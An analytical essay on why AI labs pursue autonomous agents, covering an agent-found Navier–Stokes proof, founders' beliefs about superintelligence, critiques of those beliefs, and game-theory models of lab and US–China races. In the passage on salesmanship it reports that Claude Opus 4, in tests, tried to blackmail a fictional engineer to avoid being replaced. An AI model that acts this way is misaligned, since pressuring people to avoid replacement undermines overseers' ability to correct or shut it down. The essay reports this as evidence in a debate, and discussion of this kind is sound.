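Hassabis has said for years that he wants AI in order to do science. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) the ultimate general-purpose tool for understanding the universe. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he recalls that questions about time, gravity and consciousness "haunted" him as a child. Google DeepMind says it is committed to "solving intelligence, to advance science". The record of the labs' systems is better evidence than statements like these.

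AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. A user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and repeats a cycle in which a language model alters some of the best ones and the evaluator scores the new versions.

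AlphaEvolve is only partly autonomous, because the user decides what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using it, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Its uses also extend beyond science. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, credits it with new mathematical constructions, but also lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design. Those practical uses would give Google a reason to pay for such a system even without an interest in mathematics.

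A more autonomous example came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a three-dimensional fluid obeying these equations could start out moving smoothly and reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can. In their solution, a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit, even though the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it stays smooth.

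OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to work on the problem. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to share the most useful ideas among the groups.

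The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and managed the search, and left the agents to find the proof.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. Their combined solution needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The agents found a way around this. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on these equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of adopting their method after hearing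 of their progress. OpenAI denies this.

The result supports part of Silver and Sutton's argument, because the proof was not in any human text. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and human mathematicians had already done much of the work. Imitating people evidently took the model most of the way to the frontier, and the agents' search took it further.

### What autonomy adds to systems like AlphaFold

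DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known scientific achievement of AI, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It isn't an agent, because it doesn't plan, use tools or pursue a goal. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment. In 2020 its second version predicted shapes to within the width of an atom, which solved a 50-year-old problem. DeepMind then predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins and released them for free. By the end of 2024 more than two million researchers had used AlphaFold, according to Hassabis. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed.

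If narrow systems can do this, scientists need another reason to want an agent. Hassabis names three conditions that make a problem suit the techniques behind AlphaFold: an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Agents should help most with problems that lack one of these conditions. A field with no equivalent of the 170,000 protein structures might need a system that chooses experiments, runs them and revises its ideas. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that operates a telescope or controls a robotic arm in a laboratory.

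Navier–Stokes is a poor example of this because proofs come close to meeting all three conditions. The space of possible proofs is enormous, and a computer can check any attempt written in Lean. The agents added generality, since nobody built a system for fluid equations. When the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising, staff could reassign agents from other problems by giving them new instructions.

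A general agent saves money if it is used on enough problems. Suppose a specialized system costs $50 million for each problem, while a general agent costs $5 billion to develop and then $5 million for each problem. With these made-up figures, the general agent becomes cheaper after 111 problems. If the lab also sold its agents for commercial work, such as repairing invoice software, it would need far fewer scientific problems, because customers would cover part of the $5 billion. This is probably the best scientific argument for general agents, but it depends on demand from outside science.

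It is less clear that science needs agents to choose the questions. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and expects human experts to supply the conjectures and hypotheses for the next decade or so. The Navier–Stokes agents answered a question that people had posed. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, and that in September 2026 Anthropic credited a system of 950 Claude agents with its first discovery in molecular biology. Critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. A biologist might not care who gets the credit, as long as the agents can carry out months of useful work.

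Hassabis's career suggests that a person can pursue science without building general agents. Huxiu reports that he stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and turned his full attention to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that is developing several systems like AlphaFold. But Google was absorbing DeepMind and abolishing its chief executive post, so he may not have had a free choice between the two jobs.

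### Whether curiosity can explain the spending

The scientific projects cost little compared with the labs' budgets. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems it tried, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion tokens that went into Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill of $9.9 billion would have covered about 1,500 efforts of that size, not counting the cost of training the model.

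Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in 2026, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in those three months. Hassabis told Fortune that the company needed more computing power, but "not the same amount of compute an AGI lab needs". If the frontier labs wanted only scientific results, they could probably get a great many for much less money.

One reply is that founders and their investors can want different things, as in the earlier example of the founder interested in biology. According to Huxiu, the investor Peter Thiel put $2.3 million into DeepMind for nearly half the company without believing in AGI, probably because he liked bets that others avoided. Hassabis tired of proving DeepMind's value to investors, and sold it to Google for $650 million to get computing power and the freedom to run the lab himself. Fortune reports that he turned down a higher offer from Meta, which suggests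 that he wanted something more than money. But a founder who cared mainly about how superintelligence arrives would have wanted computing power and independence just as much.

Scientific results are also good advertising. At OpenAI's August run rate, $6.5 million was less than an hour and a half of revenue, and it bought worldwide attention for a model that customers couldn't use yet. OpenAI said it released the proof partly to tell the world "what to expect from upcoming models", which could serve equally well as a public warning or a sales pitch. A company looking for publicity would choose problems that are already famous, as OpenAI did. But mathematicians also consider the Millennium problems important, and a company's desire for publicity doesn't affect whether its proof is correct.

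The timing looks more suspicious, since OpenAI began only after hearing that someone else might have found the answer first. Curiosity about fluids doesn't explain the hurry, because the answer would have been the same whoever found it. But academic mathematicians also hurry to be first. Buckmaster and Alpöge brought forward the release of three papers when word of their progress reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologetically described one of them as "AI slop".

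## The explanation from founders' beliefs about superintelligence

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few decades, and thinks it could save or destroy humanity, has a reason to hurry that customers and curious scientists lack. Hassabis may have felt both this urgency and a scientist's curiosity. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind, portrays him as a pure scientist who wants to outdo Newton and Einstein. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* whose choices settle a war between humans and aliens. A LessWrong *Book review* of the history points to a tension between these two ambitions that Mallaby leaves unresolved.

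### How the idea reached the founders

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He also thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early.

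Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. If the first machine designed by a machine is 10 points better on some scale, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the gains never total more than 20 points. If each improvement is instead 20% larger than the last, ten generations add about 260 points and the total has no ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, did more than almost anyone to spread Good's idea. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and treats the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. In 2000 he founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to bring about superintelligence, which he later came to believe would probably kill everyone.

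Shane Legg got his timeline for human-level AI from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer more than 20 years earlier, and concluded there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. This led him to return to university. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), he studied how an ideal agent would behave in unknown environments, and he won a $10,000 prize in the Singularity Institute's name. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind.

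DeepMind also met its first big investor through Yudkowsky. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, records that Hassabis met Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for. Business Insider reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing and opened with a remark about bishops and knights, rather than superintelligence, because he knew that Thiel loved chess. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's worries, invested in later rounds. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put his fund's stake at about 1%.

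The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as an unlikely best-seller that argued AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts on the subject (reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*). He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic and described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

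The people Altman thanked for reading his drafts came from a small circle. Dario Amodei, whom he singled out, later led research at OpenAI and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* relied on Bostrom's book for its account of how people might lose control of AI. In a 2023 tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI", though by then Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build it.

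Many people read Bostrom without changing careers, so these contacts don't prove that the belief motivated the founders. They do make the founders' agreement weaker evidence for the forecast, because people who learned it from the same few books didn't reach it independently.

### From believing to building

The founders' reasoning, pieced together from what they wrote, goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and may arrive within a few decades.
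2. It will decide the future, because a system that outthinks people in nearly every field can get what it wants, or what its owners want.
3. Nobody can stop humanity from building it.
4. So whoever builds it first, or most safely, matters more than almost anything else.
5. People who would build it well should therefore try to get there before people who wouldn't.

Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that stopping AI was "almost definitely not" possible, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public in a lawsuit and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk was just as worried. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him on the lab's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

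OpenAI gave the same reasoning in its 2018 Charter, arguing that it has to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company interested only in sales would have little reason to make this promise, but the promise requires nothing of OpenAI until another project gets that close, and OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case.

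Amodei reasons similarly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the idea of stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable", because if one company didn't build it, others would do so almost as fast. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that power will belong either to people in general or to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", and OpenAI is one of the few companies that could be in that handful.

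The weakest step in the founders' argument is the one from caring who builds superintelligence to building it themselves. Suppose a careless lab would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time and a careful one 10%. If the careful founders have a 25% chance of building it first, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the hurry adds five percentage points to every lab's risk, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the founders would have done more good by staying out.

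Some people who shared the founders' fears objected at the time. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post published within a week of OpenAI's launch, tells a parable in which authorities worry that one country will monopolize atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for building them. Both hemispheres blow up within a week. Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligence is possible and would decide the future, but concludes that governments should forbid it.

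Founders' beliefs about superintelligence lead them to start a new lab only when they also trust themselves to build it better than the existing labs would. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and Anthropic's had lost confidence in OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023 after years of warnings about AI. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other to build superintelligence because both feared it.

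### Where autonomy enters

In 2015 Altman's fear of superintelligence was a reason to avoid building agents. He suggested that governments require self-improving software to wait for human intervention before each new iteration. He also wanted the first superhuman machine to have no effect on the world, except to detect others like it. Bostrom had discussed "oracles", superintelligent systems confined to answering questions. Someone could accept every claim about the importance of superintelligence and still prefer to build an oracle.

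OpenAI's goal required autonomy by 2018, when its Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported this as the company's new mission. Under that definition, a system that only answers questions isn't AGI, however good its answers are, so a company that pursues AGI has to build agents. The rest of the definition could also describe a commercial goal, since employers pay for economically valuable work.

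Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected each genius to take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. Autonomy was part of Legg's thinking from the beginning, because his definition of intelligence applies only to agents.

Believers also want agents because agents could speed up the research. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), quoted in Fortune (2025), Altman considers what would happen if AI could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". AI could not do a decade of research in a month if a person had to approve every step. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it now expects AI doing AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years.

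The same document gives a safety reason. Alignment, making AI systems pursue what people intend, is a hard research problem, and OpenAI expects its researchers to need AI's help with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already proposed using AI to check the output of complex models and, later, to come up with new alignment methods. This argument is partly circular, because a lab that built only oracles would have less to align. It is stronger for someone who thinks rivals will build autonomous systems anyway.

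### The belief as a forecast

People who hold this belief think it is coming true. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help by the end of 2028. By July 2026, Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

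The early forecasts have held up fairly well. At the end of 2011, Legg predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had built one by 2019, but DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. Gato was a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it couldn't hear. Three years is a small error for a forecast that most experts dismissed. TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, thought Legg's date for human-level AI "pretty crazy" until 2023, when both began to expect it within five to 20 years. Agents have since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

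The consensus inside the labs is weaker evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI's risks at Cambridge, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If only one researcher in ten expected AGI soon, and the labs hired only from that group, everyone at the labs would expect it soon.

These successes also support only the first part of the reasoning, that very capable AI was possible and near. The claim that the first superintelligence will decide the future is separate, and the founders used to be less sure of it. In 2011 Legg thought that self-improvement beyond human level "could be very fast, could be impossible". He put the chance that human-level AI would soon lead to human extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". So far no lab's lead has been decisive, and business customers move freely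 between Anthropic and OpenAI. A believer can reply that a lead becomes decisive only once AI improves itself without help, but that makes the claim hard to test before it is too late to act on the result.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of the forecast but don't draw the founders' conclusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work, which fits METR's experience with its models. If they are right, the first lab to automate its research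 would still have to wait for hospitals, courts and companies to change how they work. A few months' lead would then matter much less, and founders would have little reason to race, though they could still build agents.

### The belief as an ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the labs inherited their goal from a family of movements. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they coined an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of enhanced or digital minds spreading through space. They trace the family back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, AGI carries over the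 eugenicists' idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can be ranked and maximized. Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives every possible agent one score, is a clear example of this idea.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers normally test a product against its intended use and such a system has none. They favor building narrow systems for defined tasks. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites their paper among several that contest the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

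In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued that an early version of the critique turns a quarrelsome set of movements, some of them on the political left, into a single conspiracy. These movements include people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so membership alone can't explain why anyone builds agents.

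Where an idea came from is a poor guide to whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also invented the statistical measure of correlation, and scientists of every political view still use it. Whether a machine can design a better machine doesn't depend on who first suggested it. But an idea's origin is fair evidence about the motives of the people who hold it. If several founders learned from the same small movement that building AGI was the most important thing a person could do, that helps to explain why they regard it as a duty. The engineering argument doesn't depend on where the idea came from and is harder to answer, although narrow tests can at least show that a general agent is safe enough for a particular job.

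Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, is less concerned with eugenics than with wishful thinking. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews his book *More Everything Forever*, which opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. Becker argues that such hopes appeal to technology billionaires because they reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, promise endless growth, and offer an escape from death. He replies, drawing on physics and biology, that exponential growth always runs into limits and that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. This is a real objection to an endless intelligence explosion, but it weakens the founders' case for hurrying less, because that case requires only a machine much better than people at research.

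The journalist Karen Hao focuses more on how the belief benefits a company. In *Empire of AI* (2025) she compares OpenAI to a colonial empire, which takes other people's resources and labour and justifies this with a civilizing mission. In her account, OpenAI's mission attracts talented staff, excuses enormous demands for money, and is vague enough for the company's leaders to reinterpret whenever they need to. Hao still thinks the believers are sincere. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an article adapted from her book, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. She reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told board members in 2023 that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI". Sutskever was talking to colleagues rather than investors, and he evidently expected AGI to be built.

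*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) adds that the belief is convenient for business. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it causes human extinction, lost profits won't matter. Companies can fund research on extinction while avoiding responsibility for harms they cause now. The paper also objects to multiplying a guessed 1% chance of catastrophe by a nearly infinite future, since the result outweighs every present concern, however poor the guess. Convenience may better explain why investors tolerate the belief than why founders adopted it, since Legg went back to university long before anyone offered him money for the idea.

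*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that the dominant vision of AI "misconstrues intelligence as autonomous rather than social and relational", and so neglects tools that would help people work together. If the labs built autonomous systems only because of ideology, we would expect customers to be asking for something else. Some may be, but the revenue from programming agents suggests that many are content with what the labs build.

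### The belief as salesmanship

A cynic would say that the founders talk about superintelligence to raise money. Investors pay more for a share in the most important invention in history than for a share in a software company, and even a warning about a product implies that it's powerful. *AI Risks* (2023) divides the people who argue about AI into factions and includes potential business revenue among their motives.

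The best evidence against a purely cynical reading is when the founders stated their beliefs. When Legg made his forecast, he was a software engineer with no AI company and nothing to gain from it. Altman's case is less clear, because although he had no AI lab when he published his warnings in early 2015, he was already an investor in start-ups. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him telling a conference that June that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that in the same month he was planning to hold back a letter calling for regulation until the new lab was under way. That suggests he paid attention to presentation, but he could still have been sincere.

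Altman's message became more optimistic once OpenAI had products to sell. In 2015 he wrote that AI might solve many of humanity's problems, but that this was "not the default case". In 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the company's latest principles put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did. Altman may have changed his mind. He now says that OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing its model GPT-2 was misplaced, and that the company learned from putting its systems into use. But he also has a commercial reason not to repeat his 2015 warnings.

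Warnings that could hurt a company should be better evidence of what its founders believe, but many of them also help sales. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, later accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it, and few companies want a hostile government. But an employer could read the warning about jobs as a promise that the product works. A better example is Anthropic's disclosure in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being replaced. That disclosure is unlikely to appeal to a customer about to give an agent access to its email.

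Anthropic's warning in June 2026 looks the most like salesmanship. The company filed confidential papers for its share sale on 1 June. Three days later it published a report in which it warned that AI might soon build its own successors, and asked the world to keep the option of slowing down. Miami Herald's *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement* quotes Leo Fan, a start-up founder, who thought that a pause only a few labs could carry out would protect those labs from competition. The timing alone proves little, because if Anthropic published a major warning about once a month, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one fell within three days of any given date.

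The article proposed that the warning was real if the language about slowing down appeared among the risks in the public S-1. But a cynical company would include that language too, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed. Anthropic's long-term computing contracts are more informative, because a real pause could leave it paying for computers it had much less use for. A company that cared only about its share price would have been safer asking for something other than a pause, unless it was confident that nobody would agree to one.

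## Explanations that do not depend on motives: rivalry and technical pressure

AI companies might have ended up building agents whatever their founders believed about superintelligence. A lab whose leaders would rather wait may build them because its rivals won't wait. The training methods that work best may also turn a system designed as a tool into an agent. If these pressures are strong enough, replacing the people in charge would change very little.

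### Two labs and two games

Suppose labs A and B each have to decide whether to build powerful agents or hold back. The numbers show how much each lab's leaders value each outcome, counting everything they care about.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, are each deciding whether to build autonomous agents. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A does one point better by building in either case, and B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a lab that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by building.

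In an assurance game, the leaders would rather that nobody built than be ahead:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A builds** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Now each lab wants to do whatever the other does. If lab A thinks lab B will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from building, so it holds back when p is above one half. Two well-meaning labs therefore get 4 each if they trust each other to hold back, but only 1 each if they don't.

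*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. But the same race can be either, depending on how dangerous the labs think it is. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, if either lab builds, both lose two points on average because a disaster would hit everyone. The payoff for building alone falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both build, each gets −1, while a lab that holds back alone gets −2, so each still builds if it expects the other to. The race is now an assurance game, in which the labs are no longer tempted to build to get ahead but may still build for fear of being left behind.

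A lab that sees very little danger may not face a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each over the race. Two who always develop unsafely expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their points. Both players therefore do better if they both develop unsafely than if they both develop safely, as long as the chance of disaster is below about 13%.

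### Telling the games apart

The labs' public support for a slowdown is poor evidence of which game-theory model fits their rivalry. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. But labs in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint (3 points) to a race (1 point), and each would do better still if the others slowed down and it didn't.

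A lab's behavior once it is confident that its rivals are holding back would be more informative. In an assurance game the lab would hold back too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on, probably in secret. The kind of agreement a lab wants is also a clue, because labs in an assurance game mainly need a way to monitor each other, whereas labs in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

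Nobody has run this test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that prompted the other labs' endorsements, Amodei (2026) warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The White House instead got AI companies to sign a voluntary accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The labs have not stopped since then, which is consistent with either game.

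The tables also leave out that real labs watch each other and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

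Starting level with safety research, both firms do better by pacing than by racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate, α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Suppose racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed. Pacing would give up 10 percentage points of growth, so it is more profitable only if racing carries a disaster risk of roughly 10% a year. Most people would call that risk outrageous, but these firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would slow down at a lower risk.

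An earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the possibility that a rival will keep racing whatever happens. If each firm thinks this likely enough, both race until disaster strikes. Better information about a rival doesn't always help, because a firm that would find out almost immediately if its rival stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark concluded that labs would need ways to verify each other's conduct, similar to those used in nuclear arms control.

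### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders thought AI might be as important as the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident it would go well. They built it anyway, which the company calls "a calculated bet" in an explanation quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. Anthropic's reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

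In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how competition for recruits could make other companies safer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic also needs strong models for its safety research. In his September essay, Amodei compared studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

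Neither argument clearly requires Anthropic to be in the lead. Amodei admits that a company can influence others from behind, though less strongly, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lab slightly behind the leader might have most of the leader's influence while doing less to speed up the field. But it would have less money for research, and fewer of the best researchers might want to work there.

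Anthropic's bet depends mostly on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does. In the assurance game, each lab that expects the other to build is right to build, and its decision confirms the other's expectation. Both can truthfully say that powerful AI was coming anyway, even though neither would have built it if it had trusted the other to hold back. The argument for the bet is much stronger if some rival would continue whatever Anthropic did.

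Andy Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's 2023 statement, objected that it hardly discussed incentives. He argued that founders, investors and employees would all gain from going faster, so Anthropic needed to give more justification for its promise to resist that pressure. Kouteiheika thinks the greater danger is that the rich and powerful will monopolize the technology, in which case a careful lab that keeps its models private is part of the problem. Later events support Matuschak's objection in one respect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) held that Anthropic was winning the race by the time Amodei called for a slower pace.

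### The United States and China

For Amodei, the most important competition is between countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, President Trump also pointed to China, answering that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times.

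How much danger this justifies depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 race model that includes this factor as "enmity". At an enmity of 0.4, a competitor regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster. For example, a careful lab might have a 40% chance of winning and cause no disaster. Cutting corners might raise its chance of winning to 60%, but its victory would then lead to disaster one time in five. Suppose the lab's own safe victory scores 1, disaster scores 0 and, for simplicity, the rival's AI would be safe. At an enmity of 0.4, care scores 0.76 and cutting corners 0.72. At an enmity of 1, care scores 0.40 and cutting corners 0.48, so cutting corners becomes the better choice even though only the lab's opinion of its rival has changed.

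China's government rejects the idea of a race. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning argued that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). After the American calls for a slowdown, her colleague Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. These statements don't show whether China is racing, because a government racing as hard as it could might say the same.

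The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes frighten us", Huxiu, 2026) replies to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It calls a slowdown an "asymmetric brake", arguing that because the Americans have the most computing power, money and software, slowing everyone down would preserve their lead and leave China permanently behind. It also predicts that safety rules will become barriers to entry, as it says export licences did for computer chips. It recommends that China do thorough safety work but keep its own pace.

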